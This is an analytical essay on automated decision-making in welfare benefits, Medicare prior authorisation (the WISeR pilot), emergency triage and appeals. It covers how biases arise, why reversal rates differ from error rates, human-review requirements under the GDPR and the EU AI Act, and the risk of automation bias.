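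The burden may also fall unevenly. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Past reviews can make a bias like this look justified. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in each of two equal-sized groups, but staff review 2,000 randomly chosen claims from the first and 1,000 from the second. They will find about 100 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Engineers who fit a model to those totals without allowing for the number of reviews would conclude that the first group is twice as risky. DWP could guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of all claims, which would give it an unbiased estimate of where errors occur.

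Having staff make the final decision doesn't correct this kind of unfairness. A caseworker can find that a disabled man's claim is correct, but she can't undo the review he has just been through, and she doesn't see the claims the model did not flag. DWP says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefits system from fraud, which is a fair concern because a list of triggers would help people avoid them. But confidentiality also means claimants may not learn why the department chose them, so outsiders need figures on who is selected and how many of those reviews find nothing wrong.

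### AI checks on food assistance in the US

In the US, much of the pressure to adopt these tools comes from a federal penalty for payment errors. The federal government normally pays for food assistance under SNAP, but under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, states with payment error rates above 6% will have to cover up to 15% of the cost. Michigan's rate last year was nearly 10%. Marketplace reported in November 2026 that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before benefits go out.

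Michigan's health and human services department, a different agency from the one that ran MiDAS, told a state Senate subcommittee in March that an AI tool now reviewed SNAP cases before payment. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, said the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months, which he called a massive improvement on what a person or team could do in a year. Michigan Public reports that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of those reviews, or about $100 per case.

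Checking before payment is reasonable because a family that receives the right amount from the start won't face a demand for repayment later. That is better than MiDAS's practice of searching years-old claims for debts. But the tool's value to the state lies mainly in lowering the official error rate, not in that $150,000. A 15% share would cost the state $150 million for every $1 billion in benefits, so even a small reduction in the error rate could be worth far more than the overpayments themselves.

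The official rate covers payments that are too high or too low to households already receiving SNAP. Wrongful refusals fall under a separate measure. A state under pressure can therefore improve its rate by correcting payments, or by demanding more documents from anyone whose case looks complicated and turning away those who don't supply them in time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a caseworker who knows that overpayments count towards the official rate and wrongful refusals don't has more reason to hesitate over approving a case than refusing one. Michigan's contractor complained of nearly the opposite staff culture in the unemployment agency.

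The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has asked the department for records on the tool. Phil Mayer, one of its lawyers, wants to know what evidence the department has that the tool works, whether it makes more mistakes when applications are complicated or come from people whose first language isn't English, and whether the department obtained the required federal approval. He also worries about the financial incentive to deny benefits in error.

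Knezek's figures cover how many cases the tool read and how much money might have been wrong, but not how many of the potential errors staff confirmed or how many would have left a family with too little. The closest thing to an evaluation of this approach is the simulation of SNAP error checks described earlier, in which no staff were observed at work.

Michigan could learn much more by having staff check a few hundred randomly chosen cases, including some from people who applied in Spanish or Arabic, without seeing the tool's output. The department would also need to count the families whose correct payment arrived late because of a false alert, since the federal error rate doesn't measure how much food they went without.

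## Appeals: from notice to correction

Michigan's false fraud findings first surfaced in appeals, but appealing takes time and some confidence, so many people with a good case never do it.

Suppose the woman whose employer cut her hours was already receiving food assistance, and the agency stops her benefits because its wage records are out of date. In the US, she can ask the state for a fair hearing, where an official who had no part in the decision reviews it.

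### From the letter to the hearing

To appeal, a claimant first has to learn about the decision, preferably before the money stops. Letters can go to old addresses and emails can look routine, as happened in Michigan. If the appeal period starts on the date printed on the letter, slow post leaves less time to appeal. Before cutting anyone off, an agency could phone people whose letters come back or whose online messages stay unopened.

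The letter also has to give reasons she can answer. "Your income exceeds the limit" states the rule but doesn't show her the mistake. If the agency writes that it counted $2,400 in wages from a named employer in March, she can see that the figure predates the cut in her hours. A trained model makes this harder, because "our system rated your claim high risk" gives her nothing to dispute. Some software can list the inputs that moved a score most, but the list doesn't show which of them the caseworker relied on. Data protection and AI laws give some people a right to an explanation, though it can be too vague to dispute.

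Next, the claimant needs the record itself. She can rebut a wage entry with a payslip, without seeing the software's source code. Proving that the software misreads everyone's wages requires its rules, its logs and someone who can interpret them. Agencies may withhold the rules and logs to prevent fraud or protect a vendor's trade secrets, and Arkansas had lost the data behind its care-hour allocations altogether.

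Whether a claimant can afford to wait for an appeal depends on whether her payments continue. Under the federal food assistance rules, a household that requests a hearing within the notice period, usually ten days, can generally keep its benefits until the hearing decision or the end of its approved benefit period. If the household loses, it has to repay the benefits it kept. Someone with little money may drop a good case for fear of that debt. A first-time applicant gets nothing while she waits, even if the agency made the same mistake in her case.

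The reviewer should be someone who was not involved in the original decision, but a new reviewer who reads only the same wage record will probably reach the same answer. She needs to be able to accept the payslip, call the employer and hear the claimant. She also needs the power to reverse the decision. If a hearing officer can decide only whether staff applied a formula correctly, someone in Arkansas whom the formula gave too few hours of care would lose the appeal, however obvious the shortfall.

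Agencies set deadlines for claimants much more readily than for themselves. States generally have 60 days to decide a food assistance appeal, which is a long time to go without the benefit. A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when the agency misses it. Automatically restoring payments on day 61 would give managers a reason to hire enough hearing officers.

Finally, the agency has to look for the same error in other people's cases. If 20 people win appeals over the same late wage file and the agency refused 500 others because of it, deciding appeals one by one helps only the 20. Australia's tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the government kept using it. An agency could record the cause of every reversal. After a few reversals with the same cause, it could search for everyone else affected and correct their claims without waiting for them to ask.

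### When review has to come before the loss

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. New York City had given people at least seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could appear in person only after the money had stopped. The Court reasoned that an eligible person cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits, and that being desperate makes it harder to fight the decision.

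It required notice with detailed reasons and a chance to speak, to present evidence and to question opposing witnesses. Recipients could bring a lawyer, though the state didn't have to supply one. The official had to decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result. An official with some earlier involvement in the case could still decide it, unless he had helped make the decision under review.

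Justice Black objected in dissent that a government that can't easily stop payments will investigate applicants exhaustively before starting them. That worry looks reasonable today, when an agency can run every new application through fraud checks. A hearing requirement protects people already receiving benefits, but it might make it harder for new applicants to get them.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance. George Eldridge had lost his benefits after the government reviewed his medical condition, and he could get a full hearing only after losing them. The Court weighed how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to cause a wrongful loss and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government and the public.

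In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court found that disability insurance, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. It also found that disability decisions rested largely on doctors' reports, so a hearing would improve them less than it would improve decisions about someone's honesty. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped. The majority's assumption about need described recipients on average and did not fit his case.

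The test resembles the earlier formula for when review reduces harm. An earlier hearing is worthwhile if

L × (reduction in the chance of a wrong decision) > C

where L is the person's loss from a wrong decision and C is the cost of the hearing. With invented figures, say that L is $3,000 and C is $400. A hearing that lowers the chance of error from 10% to 4% prevents an average loss of $180, so it isn't worthwhile on these terms. If the system is wrong 30% of the time and the hearing brings that down to 10%, it prevents $600. The Court put no numbers on the factors, and judges don't decide such cases by multiplication. But the example shows how much turns on the system's error rate. If an agency replaces its caseworkers with less accurate software, a hearing that used to be optional might become constitutionally necessary, and an agency that has never measured its errors can't say whether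 that has happened.

### Emergencies

A hearing beforehand or an appeal afterwards doesn't help someone whose father has stopped breathing. She needs to know that she can call back or ask for a supervisor. A dispatcher who takes a second call about the same patient should assess him again from the beginning, since the first priority code may be wrong. The centre can also call patients back, for example 20 minutes after sending someone with chest pain to a nurse line, so that catching a mistake doesn't depend on the patient being well enough to complain.

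In an emergency department, the equivalent of an appeal is asking the desk for a reassessment. The request usually goes to the staff who set the triage level, and they are busy. England has introduced Martha's Rule, a way to request a review from outside the treating team. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 in a London hospital in 2021 after her parents' concerns went unheeded. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner.

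Under the rule, staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff, patients and families can request an urgent review from a different team at any hour. The review is independent in the way that matters most here, because that team can examine the patient and change the treatment.

NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, of which 241, or about one in 20, led to potentially life-saving interventions. That seems a very good result for a review that takes a clinician perhaps half an hour. But the staff involved judged which interventions were potentially life-saving, and without a comparison group nobody can say how many of those patients would have died or whether the ward would have acted a little later anyway. The figures also leave out patients who were deteriorating and made no call. People who were confused,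 alone or unable to speak English are probably overrepresented among them.

The scheme isn't specific to AI, and it began with patients already admitted to hospital. A hospital could still use the same design in an AI-assisted waiting room, so that patients could request a reassessment instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

### WISeR: a refusal that is hard to appeal

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors' bills directly. Private insurers run the alternative, Medicare Advantage, and often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. Traditional Medicare rarely required it until January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington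 State.

The trial covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In 2024, about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services originally planned for the trial, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). In each state, a technology company reviews the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue the trial through 2031.

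Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the patient's records to the vendor, which uses software and clinical staff to compare them with Medicare's coverage rules. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician has to review the request before the vendor refuses it. Approvals need no such review, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as automatic approval wherever possible. The clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician is willing to disagree with the software.

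The refusal letter goes to the doctor, with a copy to the patient, and must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. Both options are useful for supplying a missing scan, but the same vendor decides each time.

A formal appeal is available only after a claim for payment is refused, so the treatment must come first. The doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay, then perform the procedure and submit the claim. The regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills automatically denies it, and the usual appeal rights then apply. The contractor reviews the claim again, normally within 60 days. If it still refuses, a separate organisation reviews the case, usually within another 60 days. Further appeals go to a judge, then an appeals council, then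 the federal courts.

This might suit a hospital that can risk an unpaid bill, but the appeal is of no practical use to an 80-year-old who can't pay for a nerve stimulator herself. She needs the refusal overturned before the operation, and only the company that issued it can do that.

A doctor can also skip prior authorisation and treat the patient at once, but the doctor or patient then bears the risk that the claim will be refused. The contractor holds the claim while the vendor asks for the records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. A clinician reviews them, and the vendor decides within three days of receiving everything. If the records don't arrive in time, the contractor refuses the claim.

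#### What the vendors earn

The vendor earns nothing for approving a request. If a refusal stands, CMS starts with what Medicare would typically have paid in that area, subtracts a percentage for savings that earlier reviews already achieved, and pays the vendor 25% of the rest. It cuts the payment by 5% or 10% if the vendor scores poorly on quality.

KFF puts the average Medicare payment for a visit involving a nerve stimulator at $17,200 in 2024. If that were the benchmark, a refusal would earn the vendor $4,300 with a good quality score and $3,870 with the worst, before the deduction for earlier savings. A vendor that fell from the best score to the worst could therefore make up the loss by issuing about 11% more refusals that are not overturned.

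CMS's defence is that wrong refusals should be overturned. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the vendor loses its payment if a later request or appeal succeeds, is paid only once per patient for a given service, and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the trial. Removal is probably a much stronger deterrent than the quality score, if vendors believe CMS would do it. The rule on lost payments only works when someone contests the refusal, so if a patient gives up, the vendor keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

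In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted hearing officers chosen by the private insurers that processed Medicare claims, partly because those insurers paid claims with federal money and so gained nothing from a refusal. WISeR's vendors do gain from refusals, but a court might still accept the pilot because people with no share in the savings decide the formal appeals. That reasoning is less convincing for patients who can't get as far as an appeal.

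#### How often vendors refuse

Roughly 62% of requests in Texas were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review at the vendor, Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The figures come from Washington Post Intelligence, not official statistics. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the trial.

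The two percentages can also be read in two ways. If the software approved 62% and Cohere's physicians approved another 22% before anyone received a refusal, the physicians accepted 58% of the requests the software passed to them. That would be good evidence that they weren't rubber-stamping refusals. If doctors first received refusals for 38% of requests and got 22 of those 38 points approved by resubmitting, then most of the initial refusals were reversed, and patients waited while their doctors found more paperwork. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to send in, which fits either reading.

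Results elsewhere look harsher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the WISeR trial. It says that two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more than it approved. In Medicare Advantage, insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. But CMS chose procedures for WISeR that it suspected doctors overused, and a vendor can refuse a request because a document is missing. Virtix's high refusal rate is a good reason to audit it, but doesn't establish that its refusals were wrong.

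#### The first months

CMS's letters to vendors describe failures at the first steps of an appeal. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, the vendor Zyter had sent no decision letters by the time CMS wrote to it. Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters, which can leave a doctor without the explanation needed to correct a mistake. CMS also questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals.

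Zyter blamed technical problems during a rushed start and said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, EFF's account of the first batch of records, describes widespread delays and reports of patient harm. But Hanson thinks the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

In a Washington State survey that Hanson cites, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two. The hospitals lose money when procedures don't go ahead, so they have a financial interest in what they report. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu quotes a Washington urology resident whose patients with severe incontinence had been refused nerve stimulation. A manager quoted by Sen. Cantwell's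 office said physicians were shocked by refusals that came "with no explanation".

PYMNTS reports that some doctors in Arizona were refused payment for treatment that the vendor Zyter had approved, because Medicare's billing system needs a tracking number that can take days to arrive. These refusals were administrative, so clinical reviewers could not have prevented them.

#### CMS's case and the evidence so far

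CMS argues that some of these procedures harm patients who don't need them, and that doctors benefit from knowing in advance whether Medicare will pay. Fraud is also a concern. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. The trial doesn't change what Medicare covers, and it excludes emergency care and services where delay would pose a substantial risk. Doctors with approval rates of at least 90% can earn an exemption, which spares them the paperwork and lets the vendors focus on other doctors.

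KFF's analysis weakens the case for prior authorisation based on spending on skin substitutes. Their use rose by 84% over those years, but the average price per service rose by 820%, and prior authorisation doesn't lower prices. A separate nationwide change to Medicare's payment rates should cut the spending by nearly 90% in 2026. Most patients in the trial will encounter prior authorisation when they need treatment for pain.

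TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a JAMA research letter that found use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six trial states compared with other states, and injections for back pain by about 15%. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, so the trial is the likely cause. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped offering a procedure because of the paperwork, leaving their patients with no refusal to appeal.

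The trial's legal position is unsettled. In May, Congress's audit office, GAO, ruled in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had called the notice guidance. The trial continued after the ruling, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Hanson reported in November that WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December. A House committee had earlier approved a bill that would cut off its funding.

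### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

We can't work out what share of all refusals were wrong from the reversal rate on appeal alone. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients or their doctors appeal 10% of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 80% of those appealed. The appeals have exposed 800 wrong refusals, and 9,000 refusals remain untested. Assuming the 200 refusals that reviewers upheld were right, the error rate for all 10,000 is between 8% (if every untested refusal was right) and 98% (if every one was wrong).

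As with Michigan's fraud findings, the cases people appeal are probably stronger than average, which pushes the reversal rate among appeals above the error rate among all decisions. But a patient with just as good a case may be too ill to appeal, or may not have understood the letter. Reviewers also make mistakes. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent a scan the insurer had never seen.

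The proportions are similar in Medicare Advantage. For 2024, KFF counted about 4.1 million full or partial refusals of prior authorisation. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

| | Refusals | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 9,000 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | about 470,000 | about 380,000 | about 3.6 million |

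The appeals changed about 9% of all refusals. The figures don't establish that 81% of refusals were mistakes or that the 91% left unchanged were sound.

The letter from Rep. DelBene's office makes the first of these errors. It cites government inspectors who found in 2018 that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed 75% of refusals on appeal, and takes this to suggest that refusals were often unfounded. But the inspectors also found that people had appealed only about 1% of refusals, so the reversals covered fewer than 1 in 100 refusals. The letter adds that a 2026 report put the reversal rate at 95% for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation. That rate is alarming and suggests that insurers are refusing some patients with very strong cases, but it can't be turned into an error rate without the share of refusals that were appealed.

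The Supreme Court saw the same difficulty in *Mathews*. The two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court thought these rates relevant but not decisive, particularly because claimants could add new evidence at every stage.

Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the same government inspectors had experts examine such a sample from refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in 2019. Of the refused prior authorisation requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 75% or 81%, but if the rate held in 2024, hundreds of thousands of people were refused care they were entitled to that year.

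Once WISeR has a reversal rate for formal appeals, that rate will be even harder to interpret, because only people who went ahead with the treatment can appeal. CMS already audits the vendors. If it had independent clinicians review 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had contested, it could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. It should publish that estimate alongside the number of refusals that vendors reversed when doctors resubmitted, because a patient who waits six weeks for a second decision has been harmed even if no one files an appeal.

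### South Africa: an appeal to the same records

An appeal can be free and open to everyone and still fail because it repeats the same check on the same data. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, roughly $20, to working-age adults with almost no income. The government introduced it during the pandemic and designed it to run online. Each month, an automated system checks applicants against tax, unemployment insurance and other public records, and checks the money paid into their bank accounts. The income limit in the disputed rules was R624 a month.

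A bank balance is poor evidence of income. If a woman's brother sends her R700 for a funeral, she appears to be over the income limit, even though she can't use the money for living expenses. A caseworker could settle the matter with one question, but the process did not give her access to a caseworker.

She could appeal to a tribunal, again online, but the regulations didn't let her add new evidence. She therefore couldn't show what the R700 was for, and another check of the same records would find the same deposit. An online-only process also shuts out people without a smartphone, data or a reliable connection, who are likely to be among the poorest applicants.

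The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, challenged the rules. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. It held that accepting applications only online was unconstitutional, and it rejected the rules' definition of income and their use of database and bank checks to exclude people. The government had defended the checks as a way to direct limited money to those who needed it most.

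The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, that normally suspends a court's order until the appeal process ends, so the ruling alone did not restore anyone's grant. Only a court case could challenge the automated checks for everyone at once, but for a person who needs R370 to eat this month, it is even slower than the tribunal.

Most of these problems could be fixed without a court. The funeral money error would be resolved if people could upload or hand in one document with an appeal, and a person read it whenever it contradicted the bank check. This would take a lot of staff time because the grant has millions of applicants. The agency could start with people just over the limit, since a single misread deposit can be what put them there.

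### When software drafts the appeal decision

Agencies have also started to use AI on appeals. In 2024, Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system to help with unemployment appeals. A human official, called a referee, still holds the hearing. The system was designed to read the transcript and other documents, compare the case with the law and earlier decisions, and draft a ruling for the referee to check. State officials said it could do in about five minutes what might take a referee several hours, and promised that no decision would go out without human review.

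The state had good reason to want this, because it had built up a large backlog of appeals during the pandemic and people without wages need an answer quickly. The design also has an advantage over South Africa's tribunal, because the transcript contains the claimant's testimony at the hearing, which the first decision-maker may never have heard.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo in 2024 that the promised time savings would happen only if the review was very cursory. Her claim is plausible because an hour's hearing produces perhaps 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. A referee who remembers the hearing can skip some of the transcript, but one who signs a draft after five minutes can't have compared it with what people said.

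Errors of fact would be especially hard to undo. If the draft says a claimant resigned when she testified that her manager sent her home, and the referee misses the error, the resignation becomes the official finding. Courts reviewing these cases don't hear the witnesses themselves. They generally accept the referee's account of the facts and concentrate on the law, so the mistake could stand.

*Goldberg*, written with human decision-makers in mind, requires a decision-maker who took no part in the original decision. A referee who has never seen the case formally meets this standard, but the software that drafts her decision may make the same mistakes as the agency's fraud software if one vendor supplied both, or if engineers fitted both to the agency's past decisions. In an invented example, the fraud software wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people whose employers misreported why they left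 their jobs. A referee who starts from the testimony might correct 60 of these refusals. If the drafting software also relies on the employer's form, a referee who usually accepts its drafts might correct 15. The agency would see only that referees were upholding more of its decisions, and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

Nevada could keep most of the speed while preserving more of the referee's independence by having her write down the outcome and the main facts straight after the hearing, before she sees a draft. The software would then write up her decision and alert her if the transcript seemed to contradict it. Deciding a random sample of appeals without a draft would show whether the drafts were changing the results.

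## When the law counts a human check as real

A caseworker opens a claim, sees a high fraud score and refuses the claim eight seconds later. Her name is on the refusal, but it's debatable whether she decided anything. This matters in Europe, where people have extra rights when a decision about them is automated and can lose those rights if a person was properly involved.

### A refused loan in Germany

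The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit clearly qualifies. Article 22 doesn't mention AI, so it covers fixed rules as well as trained models.

The GDPR allows a significant decision about a person to be fully automated only if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually have to rely on such a law. The safeguards must let the claimant give her side, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. If the decision uses health data, the agency also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

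The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

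The Court ruled that producing the score could itself be the automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it wouldn't have known how the score worked.

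The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. An agency therefore can't defend an unlawful system by pointing out that no claimant complained.

The ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong", so each new system has to be judged separately.

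### Applying the ruling to a fraud score and a triage level

Suppose a vendor sells fraud scores to a benefits agency, whose caseworkers refuse 96 of every 100 claims with a top score. This resembles the SCHUFA case. But if the caseworkers first phoned every employer, and the employers confirmed the fraud in those 96 cases, they relied on the employers rather than the score. The agency can test the score's influence by hiding it from caseworkers for a random sample of similar claims. If they still refuse about 95 in 100, the score has little influence, but if they refuse only 40, it largely determines the decision.

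Many agencies calculate their own scores, so the gap that left OQ without an explanation doesn't arise, but it's less certain that SCHUFA applies to them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the system's output, even when an official has full power to depart from it. This broader reading seems better, since otherwise an agency could weaken claimants' rights by moving the software in-house.

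A score that only selects claims for review is a harder case, because the claimant may still be paid correctly after the review. But if the agency suspends her payments during the review, the selection has already affected her significantly.

Overall agreement rates could mislead a court about triage. The Taiwanese nurses who triaged injured children rarely changed the computer's levels overall, but they changed level 2 rankings much more often, so their involvement was real where it mattered most. A judge who applied SCHUFA to a European hospital with similar figures might still conclude that the computer was deciding.

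When a voice agent classifies a collapse as routine, that is a much clearer example of a solely automated decision. Article 22 would entitle the caller to human intervention, but this helps only if she can get it during the same call.

### What "meaningful" means

Under guidelines from EU data protection regulators, a human's role must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, uses the guidelines to explain UK law as well. The Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides would lack the required authority. The caseworker who took eight seconds has authority and perhaps competence, so her case depends on whether her check was a token gesture, and the guidelines set no minimum time for one.

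An Austrian court gave more detail in September 2025. The case appears to be the one about the employment service's algorithm for job seekers, which Green criticised. According to Shoosmiths, several safeguards counted against treating the decisions as solely automated. The service trained its advisers to make their own assessments, and they routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the job seekers. There was also moderation of decisions and a right to independent review.

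Discussing the result with the job seeker is probably the most useful of these, because the adviser can learn something that isn't in the file. But an office could follow every procedure on the list and still have advisers who override the wrong cases.

Once a person's involvement in a decision counts as meaningful, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant loses the rights it gives to human intervention and to challenge the decision. She has to rely on the ordinary appeal process and her other data protection rights. Agencies therefore have good reason to add a reviewer and to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

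### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by regulating systems that assist people as well as those that replace them. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients.

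The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. A provider (the company that develops the system) can also claim an exemption for a listed system if its own assessment finds no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects that people can over-rely on a system even if it only supports their decision. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, so fraud scores should not qualify. The provider of a tool that summarises claims might still try to use it, although a summary that omits a payslip can cause a wrongful refusal.

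Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

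Before first using a system of this kind, a public body must assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must also cover how human oversight will work and how people can complain. A 2026 amendment lets the body refer to its data protection assessment, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an assessment focused on privacy may barely cover whether a nurse has time to question a triage level.

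Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output has a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22, this one applies even if a caseworker made the decision. It doesn't include a right to have the decision changed, so it would mainly help in preparing an appeal.

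The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain to a person, in terms she can understand, how the system actually used her data, and that sending her a formula isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

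### What applies before December 2027

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force and postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for Annex III uses, including benefits, dispatch and triage, now apply from 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms this date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

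Some systems may have longer to comply. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Triage software can be both a medical device and an Annex III system, so its vendor might argue for the later date. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, mentioned in Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, may help settle this. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a significant redesign brought them under the rules sooner. Cuatrecasas says the Omnibus clarifies the scope of that grace period.

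The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the new dates as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right may have begun in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would risk finding that it did not yet apply.

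In the meantime, the GDPR applies in full. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the AI Act's bans on certain practices also apply, as do most of its transparency duties since 2 August 2026. One of these duties is to tell people they are dealing with an AI system when this isn't obvious, which should help someone who rings a voice agent.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to help staff learn about it and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

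For now, people have clearer protection if no human was involved than if a caseworker approved the refusal without reading it. In the second case, the claimant has to show that the caseworker's role was token, and the agency holds most of the evidence.

### The duty to make people aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt it will work as written. It requires the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls workload, training and how managers treat staff who disagree with the system. A provider could display a daily warning about automation bias while the deploying agency gave each reviewer 200 cases a shift.

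They argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires competent and trained overseers. That reading is sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and a court could disagree.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably look for signs that staff had over-relied on the system. One wrong refusal is weak evidence of this, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software. Experiments are expensive to run afterwards. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* therefore expects cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could check the logs for decisions made suspiciously fast.

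Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which software selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer might still consider the process fair, and it would be difficult to prove whether she had deferred to the software or used her own judgement. The same problem arises when a caseworker judges whether someone's hardship is serious enough.

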